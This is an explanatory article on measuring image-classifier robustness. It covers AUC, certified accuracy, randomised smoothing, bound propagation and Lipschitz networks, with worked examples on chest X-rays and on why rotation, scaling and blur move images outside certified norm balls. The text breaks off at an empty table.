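# Certified accuracy and AUC of image classifiers under rotation, scaling, blur and other natural shifts

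## What do certified accuracy, AUC and natural shift measure?

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes an image and outputs a label such as "cat", "stop sign" or "pneumonia". Developers usually judge it by its accuracy on test images from the same source as the training images, but the images it sees in use can be different. Someone may deliberately change an image, too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gives a different label. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Images can also change without anyone intending it, because a hospital buys a new scanner, a camera hangs at a slight angle or fog comes in. Researchers developed robustness certificates, which are mathematical proofs that a classifier's output cannot change under small alterations, with deliberate alterations in mind. It is harder to tell whether these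 certificates are useful when the scanner or the weather changes, and people can easily argue about this while using different measures.

### Scores, thresholds and AUC

A classifier that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia gives each image a score, say between 0 and 1. The hospital picks an *operating threshold*, and scores above it count as positive. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls the threshold a decision parameter rather than a model parameter, because changing it doesn't change the network. *Accuracy* is the share of images classified correctly, so it depends on both the network and the threshold.

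Suppose the classifier scores ten X-rays, five from patients with pneumonia and five from healthy ones:

| Patients | Scores |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.60, 0.35 |
| Healthy | 0.70, 0.45, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier flags four of the five pneumonia cases and misses the one scored 0.35. It clears four of the five healthy patients and wrongly flags the one scored 0.70. It is right on eight of the ten patients, so its accuracy is 80%.

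Each threshold from 1 to 0 gives a true positive rate (the share of pneumonia cases above the threshold) and a false positive rate (the share of healthy patients above it). Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate gives the *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve*. The threshold of 0.5 gives the point with a false positive rate of 0.2 and a true positive rate of 0.8. *AUC* is the area under the curve. It is 1 if some threshold separates the two groups perfectly and 0.5 for random guessing.

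AUC can also be computed without drawing the curve, as the fraction of positive-negative pairs in which the positive has the higher score. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains it this way for a classifier of stars. Five patients with pneumonia and five without make 25 pairs. The pneumonia cases at 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75 each outscore all five healthy patients, which gives 15 pairs in the right order. The case at 0.60 outscores four healthy patients and the case at 0.35 outscores three, so 22 of the 25 pairs are in the right order and AUC is 0.88.

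The two definitions agree because each healthy patient adds one strip to the area under the curve. The strip is a fifth wide and as tall as the share of pneumonia cases that score above that patient. From the highest-scoring healthy patient to the lowest, the heights are 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1, and 0.2 × 4.4 is again 0.88. For continuous scores, *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) proves the same identity with an integral in place of the strips:

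$$\text{AUC}=\int f_p(x)\,F_n(x)\,dx=\Pr(x_p>x_n)$$

Here $f_p$ is the density of the positives' scores and $F_n(x)$ is the share of negatives that score below $x$.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a new scanner halved every score in the table, no patient would score above 0.5, so accuracy would drop to 50% while AUC stayed at 0.88. Such a gap suggests that the problem is the threshold rather than the ranking.

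AUC is defined for two classes, but the standard research datasets have more. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 32×32-pixel photographs, and ImageNet has a thousand classes of larger ones. On these datasets, a network scores each class and outputs the one with the highest score, so there is no threshold to set. One can still compute an AUC by treating one class as positive and the rest as negative, but work on certificates that uses these datasets mostly reports accuracy.

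### Norm balls and certificates

To a computer, a CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. Subtracting one image from another gives a list of 3,072 differences, and a *norm* turns that list into a single size. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single difference. A *norm ball* of radius $\varepsilon$ around an image $x$ is then the set of all images no further away than $\varepsilon$:

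$$B_\varepsilon(x)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon\}$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, illustrate the scale of ℓ2 changes. On the usual 0-to-255 scale of pixel values, a change of ℓ2 size 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 (from black to white), ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 allows every value in the image to change by up to 8 at once. If all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image change by 8, the ℓ2 distance is about 1.7, so the new image lies outside the ℓ2 ball of radius 1. An image with one pixel flipped from black to white lies on the edge of that ℓ2 ball but far outside the ℓ∞ ball. Neither ball contains the other, so a radius is hard to interpret without knowing the norm.

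The norm is a rough measure of what a person would notice. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022) describes it as a common proxy for perceptibility, which is subjective.

A *certificate*, in its most common form, is a proof that the classifier's prediction is the same everywhere in a norm ball around one image. This is stronger than a failed attack. If someone searches the ball for an image that flips the label and finds none, a better search might still succeed. A certificate rules that out, either outright or with a stated probability. (Randomised smoothing, the method that Cohen and his co-authors use, takes a majority vote of a network over many noisy copies of the image and belongs to the probabilistic sort.)

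The *certified radius* of an image is the radius of the largest ball around it in which the label is proven not to change. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan et al., 2020) distinguishes it from the robust radius, which is the distance to the nearest image that the classifier labels differently. The certified radius can never exceed the robust radius, but it can be much smaller, because computing the robust radius of a deep network exactly is very difficult and practical methods compute a lower bound instead. A small certified radius may therefore mean that a nearby image gets a different label, or only that the bound is loose.

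A proof that the prediction is constant also doesn't show that it is right. The classifier can call a healthy lung diseased throughout a large ball. *Certified accuracy* at radius $r$ therefore counts only correct predictions. Cohen and colleagues define it as the fraction of test images that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least $r$. Suppose a classifier gets four of five test images right, with certified radii of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. It gets the fifth wrong, so that image doesn't count toward certified accuracy at any radius, even though its certified radius is 0.7.

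| Radius $r$ | Correct images with a certificate of at least $r$ | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 40% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 20% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0% |

For methods that never abstain, certified accuracy at radius 0 is the same as ordinary accuracy. It never rises as the radius grows, because images can lose their certification but not gain it. A paper that reports certified accuracy without stating the radius and norm leaves out most of the information.

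Since the curves of two classifiers can cross, Zhai and colleagues also report a single number, the *average certified radius* (ACR), which is the mean of the certified radii over the test set, with wrong answers counted as zero. In the example it is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0) / 5 = 0.40. They note that ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. Each correctly classified image in the example adds a bar with height 1/5 and length equal to its certified radius, and the stacked bars fill that area.

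ACR is an area under a curve, but it differs from AUC. AUC compares the scores of positives and negatives and cannot exceed 1, whereas ACR is a distance in pixel space that involves no comparison between images and has no upper limit. A classifier that outputs the same class for every image has an AUC of 0.5, but *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that its ACR can be arbitrarily large given enough computation.

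### Natural shift and the corruption test sets

A *natural shift* is any change in the test images that no attacker chose. Rotation turns an image around a point, and scaling enlarges or shrinks it. Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours. A change in brightness makes the whole image lighter or darker, and fog adds a pale, uneven haze.

The standard way to test for some of these is a pair of datasets from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the ImageNet validation images and applied 15 kinds of corruption by algorithm, each at five levels of severity, which makes 75 altered versions of the set. This is ImageNet-C, and CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. The corruptions fall into four groups:

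- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Most of the corruptions imitate conditions that cameras encounter. Defocus blur imitates a lens out of focus, motion blur a camera that moves quickly, and brightness the strength of daylight. The fog is computer-generated and differs from image to image. There are also four extra corruptions, one per group, so some counts reach 19. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) gives 19 for the CIFAR version and 15 for the ImageNet version. It also lists later sets, including one with ten corruptions that look as different from the original ones as possible and one that takes the scene's three-dimensional geometry into account.

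The 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C do not include rotation or scaling. Hendrycks and Dietterich put those in a companion dataset, ImageNet-P, which consists of short sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame, and is used to measure how often the prediction changes. Elastic stretching moves pixels and zoom blur involves magnification, but neither is a substitute for rotation or scaling. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C therefore does not show how well a classifier copes with a tilted camera.

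Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish corruption robustness from adversarial robustness. Corruption robustness is an average, namely how often $f(c(x))=y$ for a randomly drawn corruption $c$ and test image $x$ with label $y$. Adversarial robustness is the worst case over all small changes $\delta$ in a norm ball. A classifier can do well on average and still fail on one particular fog pattern. For each corruption, their summary score, the mean corruption error, adds up a network's errors over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet (an early deep network that serves as the baseline). It then averages the results over the 15 corruptions with equal weight, even though most cameras encounter motion blur more often than frost.

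All of these shifts are simulated. The alternative is to collect new images. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) use ImageNetV2, a reproduction of the ImageNet test set with newly collected images, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. They also use neighbouring video frames that look alike to people. They reserve the word "natural" for unmodified images and call simulated fog "synthetic". They also use ImageNet-A, which is hard to classify under any definition because its photographs are unaltered but its makers selected them for being misclassified by a particular network.

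This distinction matters for certificates. With a simulated shift, each altered image comes from an original with the same label through a known transformation, such as a rotation by 5 degrees, so one can measure how far the image moved. A photograph from another hospital has no such original. It must also be labeled separately, and the comparison is fair only if the labels are right and the classes match. Taori and colleagues therefore use human-reviewed test sets and compare accuracy on the classes that both sets share.

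### One rotated X-ray, four different numbers

In the chest X-ray example, let $x$ be an image with true label $y$, and let $x_5$ be the same image rotated by 5 degrees because the patient stood a little crooked. A report could use at least four different quantities to describe how the classifier handles this rotation.

The simplest test is to run the classifier on $x_5$ and check whether it outputs $y$. The share of right answers over a whole test set of rotated images is *plain accuracy on shifted images*. It doesn't guarantee anything about untested angles, so a classifier that is right at 5 degrees may be wrong at 3. We can compare models by this accuracy or by how far it falls below their accuracy on the standard test set, and the two comparisons can favor different models. Taori and colleagues give the example of a model that goes from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on the shifted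 one, while another goes from 90% to 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, even though it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5.

One can also compute a norm-ball certificate with $x_5$ at the centre. If the certified radius is 0.3, every image within 0.3 of $x_5$ gets the same label as $x_5$. If that label is right, $x_5$ counts towards *certified accuracy on shifted images* at any radius up to 0.3. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) computes certified radii around the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C, averages them into an ACR for each corruption and then averages across corruptions. The result measures how much protection against an attacker remains after the image has shifted. It does not guarantee anything about rotation, because the proof does not connect $x_5$ with $x$, or with the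 same X-ray at 6 degrees. A smaller radius around $x_5$ than around $x$ also doesn't mean that the certificate around $x$ has failed, because that certificate applies only to images inside its own ball and covers the rotation only if $x_5$ is one of them.

A *transformation certificate* does cover the rotation. It is a proof that $f(R_\theta x)=f(x)$ for every angle $\theta$ in a range, say from −5 to 5 degrees, where $R_\theta x$ is the X-ray $x$ rotated by $\theta$. If the classifier is right on $x$, it must also be right on $x_5$, the X-ray rotated by 5 degrees, and on the versions at 3 and 4.9 degrees that nobody tested. Such a proof requires a formula for the shift with a parameter, which is possible for rotation or brightness but hardly possible for "another hospital". Sun, Mehra and colleagues leave these certificates aside because they cover corruption types known in advance, and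 the interest there was in unseen ones. The proof also covers only the shifts in the formula, so a certificate for rotation alone doesn't cover an X-ray that is both crooked and blurred.

The remaining quantity, a *distributional certificate*, is a lower bound on accuracy or AUC that holds for every population of images within a stated distance of the original one. For example, it might guarantee at least 78% accuracy. If tilting every patient's X-ray by 5 degrees produces a population within that distance, the bound applies to it, even if nobody listed rotation beforehand. But the guarantee covers the population as a whole, so the classifier may still be wrong on up to 22% of the images, possibly including $x_5$.

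## How is a norm-ball certificate computed, and what does it promise?

Even a small norm ball around a photograph contains too many images to check one by one, so a certificate needs an argument that covers all of them at once. Researchers mostly use one of three methods. Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier out of many noisy runs of a network, and the proof relies only on the statistics of those runs. Bound propagation takes an ordinary network and computes, layer by layer, bounds on its outputs that hold for the whole ball. Lipschitz-bounded networks have layers that limit how fast the scores can change as the image changes.

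### Randomised smoothing

The method starts from any network $f$, called the base classifier, and a noise level $\sigma$. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value in the image, runs $f$ on the noisy copy and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier $g$ outputs the label that $f$ is most likely to give:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c \Pr\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

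The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. With $\sigma=0.25$, the ℓ2 distance between a CIFAR-10 image and a noisy copy is typically about 14, while the certified radius is below 1.

Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

1. Run $f$ on 100 noisy copies and take the most common label, say "cat", as the candidate.
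2. Run $f$ on 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get the label "cat". (Picking the winner and estimating its share from the same copies would make the share look too high.)
3. From that count, compute a number $p$ that lies below the true probability of "cat" with 99.9% confidence.
4. If $p$ is above one half, output "cat" with the certified ℓ2 radius $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Otherwise abstain.

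Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point, in standard deviations above the mean, below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies. It is 0 for $p=0.5$, 1.28 for $p=0.9$ and 2.33 for $p=0.99$. With $\sigma=0.25$, the radius is therefore 0.32 for $p=0.9$ and 0.58 for $p=0.99$.

The confidence bound makes the radius a little smaller than the raw count would give. If the classifier labels 99,000 of the 100,000 copies "cat", $p$ is about 0.989 rather than 0.99, and the radius is 0.57. If it labels 990 of only 1,000 copies "cat", $p$ drops to about 0.976 and the radius to 0.49.

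To see where the formula comes from, suppose an attacker changes the image by $\delta$. The noisy copies now come from a cloud centred on $x+\delta$ instead of $x$. The two clouds overlap, so a network that outputs "cat" on 90% of the cloud around $x$ must also do so on much of the cloud around $x+\delta$. Cohen and colleagues prove that the worst possible $f$ has a flat decision boundary at right angles to $\delta$, with all its errors on the side towards which the image moves. For this $f$, the probability of "cat" falls to

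$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

With $p=0.9$ and $\sigma=0.25$, a change of size 0.25 still leaves "cat" with at least 61% of the probability. A change of size 0.32 can bring it down to 50%, and beyond that the majority can flip. The proof depends on $f$ only through $p$, so it works for a network of any size and design. The votes alone can't justify a larger radius, because for any change bigger than $R$, some $f$ with the same vote share would give a smoothed classifier that changes its label.

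Sampling also limits the radius. Even if the classifier labels all 100,000 copies "cat", the true probability of "cat" might be slightly below 1, and the 99.9% lower bound is $0.001^{1/100{,}000}\approx0.99993$. This gives a radius of 3.8σ (Cohen and colleagues round it to 4σ), or 0.95 for $\sigma=0.25$. With 10,000 copies the limit is 3.2σ, so using ten times as many copies raises it by only a fifth. In practice, certifying larger radii means adding more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. The ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues got 67% of unaltered images right at $\sigma=0.25$, but only 44% at $\sigma=1$.

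The short formula groups all the other labels together, so if "cat" has a probability of 45% and no other label has more than 20%, the procedure abstains despite the clear lead. A longer formula, $R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$, also uses the runner-up's probability $p_B$ and gives a radius of 0.09 here. But it requires confidence bounds on several classes that all hold at once. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) argue that some earlier work divided the permitted error probability incorrectly between these bounds, so its certificates could be wrong more often than stated. The safe correction divides the error probability by the number of classes, a thousand on ImageNet, which shrinks the radii. The paper's method recovers part of this loss by treating the unlikely classes as one group.

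The main drawback of smoothing is the computation it requires. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) put the usual number of network runs at 10,000 to 100,000 per image. On one graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. Prediction without a certificate is much faster. With 100 noisy copies, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, but the procedure abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies.

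Smoothing also needs a base classifier that works on noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on such images, and Lin and colleagues show that certified accuracy drops sharply without this training. The alternative is to remove the noise from the copies before classifying them. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) does this by placing a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, in front of an existing classifier. The proof still holds because the denoiser and classifier together can serve as $f$. On ImageNet, the denoiser has 552 million parameters and the classifier has 305 million, far more than bound propagation can handle.

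### Bound propagation

Smoothing certifies $g$ and leaves $f$ itself as fragile as before. Bound propagation certifies an ordinary network directly, and the result holds with certainty. A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show how:

$$z=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2)-\max(0,\;x_1-x_2)-0.35$$

Each $\max(0,\cdot)$ is one neuron, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. The network outputs "cat" if $z$ is above 0 and "dog" otherwise. For the two-pixel image (0.6, 0.4), the neurons output 1.0 and 0.2, so $z=0.45$ and the label is "cat". To certify an ℓ∞ ball of radius $\varepsilon$, we must show that $z$ stays above 0 when each pixel changes by up to $\varepsilon$.

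*Interval bounds* give a lower and an upper limit for each number in the network. With $\varepsilon=0.15$, $x_1$ lies between 0.45 and 0.75 and $x_2$ between 0.25 and 0.55. The sum neuron therefore outputs at least 0.7, and the difference neuron at most 0.5. The lower bound on $z$ is 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.35 = −0.15, which is too low to give a certificate. The bound is loose because it combines the smallest sum, which requires $x_1=0.45$, with the largest difference, which requires $x_1=0.75$, and $x_1$ cannot have both values at once.

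*Linear relaxation* avoids most of this by keeping the bounds as functions of the pixels. The input to the difference neuron lies between −0.1 and 0.5. Over that range, the neuron's output never exceeds the straight line that rises from 0 to 0.5, which is $\frac56(x_1-x_2+0.1)$. Replacing the neuron with this line gives

$$z\;\ge\;x_1+x_2-\tfrac56(x_1-x_2+0.1)-0.35\;=\;\tfrac16x_1+\tfrac{11}{6}x_2-0.433$$

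The right-hand side is smallest at $x_1=0.45$ and $x_2=0.25$, where it equals 0.10. The label is therefore "cat" throughout the ball.

At $\varepsilon=0.2$ the same calculation gives a lower bound of −0.05, which is too low to certify the ball. *Branch and bound* then splits the ball into two cases. If $x_1\ge x_2$, the difference neuron passes its input on and $z=2x_2-0.35$, which is at least 0.05. If $x_1<x_2$, the neuron outputs 0 and $z=x_1+x_2-0.35$, which is at least 0.25. Since $z$ is positive in both cases, the certificate holds.

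| Radius $\varepsilon$ | Lower bound on $z$ from intervals | From linear relaxation | After the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.20 | −0.35 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | −0.55 | −0.20 | −0.05 |

At 0.25 no method can succeed, because the ball contains the image (0.6, 0.15), which the network labels "dog". The true limit is 0.225.

Interval bounds take little more computation than two ordinary runs of the network, but they get looser as the network gets deeper. Branch and bound can reach the exact answer, but each neuron whose sign is uncertain may double the number of cases, so 20 such neurons can produce over a million cases. Experiments therefore use small networks trained to be easy to verify.

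Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, show how much this training matters. They trained a seven-layer network on adversarial examples, and it withstood a standard suite of attacks on 72% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. But their verifier, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. They then trained another network of the same design, partly to imitate the first and partly to have tight interval bounds. This network withstood the attacks on 68% of images, and the verifier certified 65%. Low certified accuracy may therefore mean only that a network is hard to analyse.

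### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

The Lipschitz constant of a network is the largest change in its score per unit of change in its input. If the score is a margin $m$ away from the decision boundary and the constant is at most $L$, the label cannot change within a distance of $m/L$ of the input. With more than two classes, the certified radius is the smallest of the radii computed between the top class and each of the others.

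Multiplying the limits of the individual layers gives an upper limit on $L$. In the two-neuron network, the step from $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(x_1+x_2,\;x_1-x_2)$ lengthens every change by a factor of $\sqrt2$. The neurons don't lengthen any change, and subtracting one neuron's output from the other can lengthen it by up to another factor of $\sqrt2$. The product is 2, so the certified ℓ2 radius at (0.6, 0.4) is 0.45/2 = 0.225. This radius happens to be exact, because lowering $x_2$ by 0.225 brings $z$ to 0.

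Usually the product is far too large. For example, if one layer doubles one number and halves another, and the next layer undoes this, the two layers together change nothing, so their true constant is 1. But the product of their separate constants is 4, which makes the certified radius four times too small.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this slack by building the network from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length. Image networks normally mix neighbouring pixels with small filters called convolutions. The paper proves that a filter applied to a single channel preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, possibly with a change of sign, so the network uses shifts instead. Computing a certificate takes one run of the network, and the certificate holds with certainty. The ImageNet versions have one to two billion parameters,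 so size is no longer the obstacle it was for this approach. The restriction on the layers still lowers accuracy. The best version classifies 57% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, while the classifier in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* gets 88.6% before smoothing.

### Certified accuracy on unshifted images

Recent smoothing results build on removing the noise. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, observe that the denoiser estimates the noise inaccurately, so the classifier receives slightly wrong images. They search for the noise that misleads the classifier most and train the classifier on the resulting images. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) drops the separate denoiser and trains one network to give noisy and clean versions of an image similar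 internal representations.

The table shows results for the three kinds of certificate. The last column gives accuracy on unaltered images, with no certificate required.

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Method | Certified accuracy | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 (0.14) | Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 72/255 (0.28) | Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues | 68.6% | 92.7% |
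| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 (0.42) | Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues | 55.8% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.75 | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 54.6% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 1.0 | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 46.6% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | Bound propagation, Melis and colleagues | 65.1% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Bound propagation, Melis and colleagues | 35.8% | 53.7% |
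| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 (0.14) | Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.5 | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 79% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.5 | Smoothing, *Robust Representation Consistency Model* | 64.0% | up to 77.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues | 22.4% | 41.0% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 64% | 79% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | Smoothing, *Robust Representation Consistency Model* | 51.2% | up to 77.4% |

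Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1.0 in 2019, so progress has been substantial, though it is hard to say how substantial. The 74% and 64% reported by Hedayatnia and colleagues are based on 100 test images, so their margin of error is about nine points either way. The *Robust Representation Consistency Model* paper used 500. The two papers also report different figures for a shared baseline, the diffusion method from 2022. At radius 1.0, Hedayatnia and colleagues list it at 54% to 59%, whereas the other paper re-ran it with a different classifier and got 41.4%. The ten-point and thirteen-point gaps between the two papers in the table may therefore be due more to the choice of classifier and test images than to the methods.

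Hu and colleagues obtained their Lipschitz figures on CIFAR-10 by adding artificially generated images to the training data. Without those images, their best result at 36/255 is 73.2%. On ImageNet, they trained a separate model for each radius, so no single network achieves both 41.2% and 22.4%. At radius 1.0, smoothing certifies more than twice as many ImageNet images as the Lipschitz method, but its certificates have a small probability of error and require thousands of times as many network runs per image.

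Results for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 can sometimes be compared. On CIFAR-10, the corners of the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255 are at an ℓ2 distance of 0.43, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.5 covers the whole ball. Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 62.8% accuracy at ℓ2 radius 0.5, close to the 65.1% from bound propagation at ℓ∞ radius 2/255. At ℓ∞ radius 8/255, the corners are 1.74 away, and smoothing can certify little at that distance. The highest certified accuracy Melis and colleagues list for this ℓ∞ radius is 40.4%, from SortNet, a specialised network with a built-in Lipschitz bound.

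### What the certificate guarantees

A certificate covers the ball around one chest X-ray, so each new X-ray needs its own. A certified accuracy of 60% on a test set estimates how often the classifier will be both right and certifiable on new images from the same source. This is an ordinary statistical estimate, and the proofs behind the certificates don't extend it to images from another scanner.

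Researchers can leave wrong predictions out of certified accuracy because their test images have true labels. A new patient's X-ray has no such label, so a doctor who sees a large certified radius knows only that small changes to the pixels wouldn't alter the prediction, which could still be wrong.

The guarantee also depends on the operating threshold. The two-neuron network has a score of 0.45 and a threshold of 0, which gives a radius of 0.225. Raising the threshold to 0.25 shrinks the margin to 0.20 and the radius to 0.10. A hospital that resets its threshold after installing a new scanner must recompute its certificates. This takes one subtraction and one division with a Lipschitz bound, but smoothing requires counting the votes again.

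Smoothing adds two conditions. At 99.9% confidence, up to one certificate in a thousand may be false, or ten in a test set of 10,000 images. The certificate also applies to the exact majority label, which a deployed system only estimates from a limited number of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can push the vote close to even, so that the system abstains. The guarantee only rules out a change of label, so it doesn't prevent this.

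The certificate gives no information about the label outside the ball. The image (0.6, 1.0) is 0.6 away from (0.6, 0.4), well beyond the certified radius of 0.225, and the two-neuron network still labels it "cat" with a score of 1.25. The image (0.6, 0.15) is only 0.25 away and gets the label "dog". A Lipschitz bound limits how far the score can move at any distance, but past the certified radius that limit no longer determines the label. If a tilt or blur moves an X-ray further than its certified radius, the classifier may well still be right, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

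## Why do rotation, scaling and blur leave the norm ball?

Tilting an X-ray by a few degrees hardly changes what a radiologist sees, but it changes many pixel values, and a norm measures those changes whether or not they matter to a person. A few simple images suffice to compare the resulting distances with typical certified radii, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞.

### Brightness and moving edges

Adding 0.1 to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image moves it by 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.5 in ℓ2, which is eleven times the radius of 0.5. That radius allows a uniform change of 0.009, or 2.3 of the 255 grey levels. The allowed change is smaller for larger images because they have more values. At 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, it is about a third of one grey level. The ℓ∞ ball allows a change of 8 levels at any image size, but brightening by 0.1 changes each value by 25.5 levels.

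Rotation, scaling and blur mostly change pixels near edges. In a 32 × 32 colour image whose right half is 0.5 brighter than its left half, moving the edge sideways by one pixel changes one column of 32 pixels, each with three colour values. The ℓ2 distance is therefore 0.5 × √96 ≈ 4.9, and the ℓ∞ distance is 0.5, about sixteen times 8/255. The shifted image would stay within the ℓ2 ball only if the two halves differed by at most 13 grey levels, which is a very faint edge.

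Moving the edge by four pixels changes four columns but only doubles the distance, to 9.8, because ℓ2 distance grows with the square root of the number of changed values. For a small object, the distance eventually stops growing. *A Theory for Optical flow-based Transport on Image Manifolds* (2011) gives the example of a black disc on a white background, where the distance stays the same once the disc has moved by more than its own diameter. With a striped pattern, the distance returns to zero whenever the stripes line up again. *Manitest* (2015) notes that a strongly transformed image can therefore be closer to the original than a mildly transformed one.

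### Rotation and scaling

Rotating an image by an angle $\theta$ around its centre moves a point at distance $r$ from the centre by $2r\sin(\theta/2)$. Scaling by a factor $s$ moves it by $|s-1|\,r$. The corner pixels of a 32 × 32 image are 21.9 pixels from the centre, so a 5-degree rotation moves them by 1.9 pixels and a 10% enlargement by 2.2. Points near the centre hardly move.

If we rotate the image with the vertical edge by 5 degrees, the ends of the edge move by about 1.4 pixels and its middle stays in place. The ℓ2 distance between the original and rotated images is about 3.6. Enlarging the image doesn't move this edge, because it runs through the centre. An edge 8 pixels to the right of the centre would move by about 0.8 pixels under a 10% enlargement, and the ℓ2 distance between the two images would be 3.8.

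These figures assume *interpolation*. After a rotation, most new pixel positions fall between the old ones, so software usually fills each new pixel with a weighted average of the four nearest old pixels. This averaging slightly blurs the image. In an extreme case, shifting alternating black and white columns by half a pixel turns them into uniform grey. Because each rotation adds blur, rotating an image twice by 15 degrees gives a different result from rotating it once by 30, as *TSS* (2020), a paper on certifying image transformations, points out. A physically tilted camera doesn't add this blur, since it records the tilted scene directly.

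Software must also fill the parts of the new image that the old one doesn't cover. A 5-degree rotation leaves about 4% of a square image uncovered, or 41 of 1,024 pixels, and shrinking by 10% leaves a frame covering 19% of the image. Rotation shouldn't change a plain mid-grey image, but filling the uncovered pixels with black after a 5-degree rotation moves it by 5.5 in ℓ2. Filling them with copies of the nearest pixels leaves the image unchanged. The distance for a 5-degree rotation therefore depends on the filling rule as well as on the picture.

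### Blur and fine detail

Averaging each pixel with its left and right neighbours turns the sharp edge into a short ramp. The two columns next to the edge each change by a third of the contrast, or 0.17, so the ℓ2 distance is 2.3 and the ℓ∞ distance is 42.5 grey levels.

For other images, it helps to describe the picture as a sum of waves, which are regular patterns of light and dark. Broad waves make up the large areas of a picture and short ones its fine detail. A blur multiplies the height of each wave by a factor $H(f)$ that depends on its frequency $f$, the number of repeats per pixel. For the three-pixel average, $H(f)=\frac13(1+2\cos 2\pi f)$. With suitable scaling, the sum of squared pixel values equals the sum of squared wave heights $|X(f)|^2$, also known as the image's energy. The distance between an image $x$ and its blurred version $Bx$ is therefore

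$$\|x-Bx\|_2^2=\sum_f \big(1-H(f)\big)^2\,|X(f)|^2$$

The squared distance is the energy of what the blur removes. The formula is exact if the blur wraps around at the image borders. The table applies the formula to a 32 × 32 image of vertical stripes whose brightness varies smoothly between 0.25 and 0.75.

| Stripes repeat every | Height kept after the blur | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|
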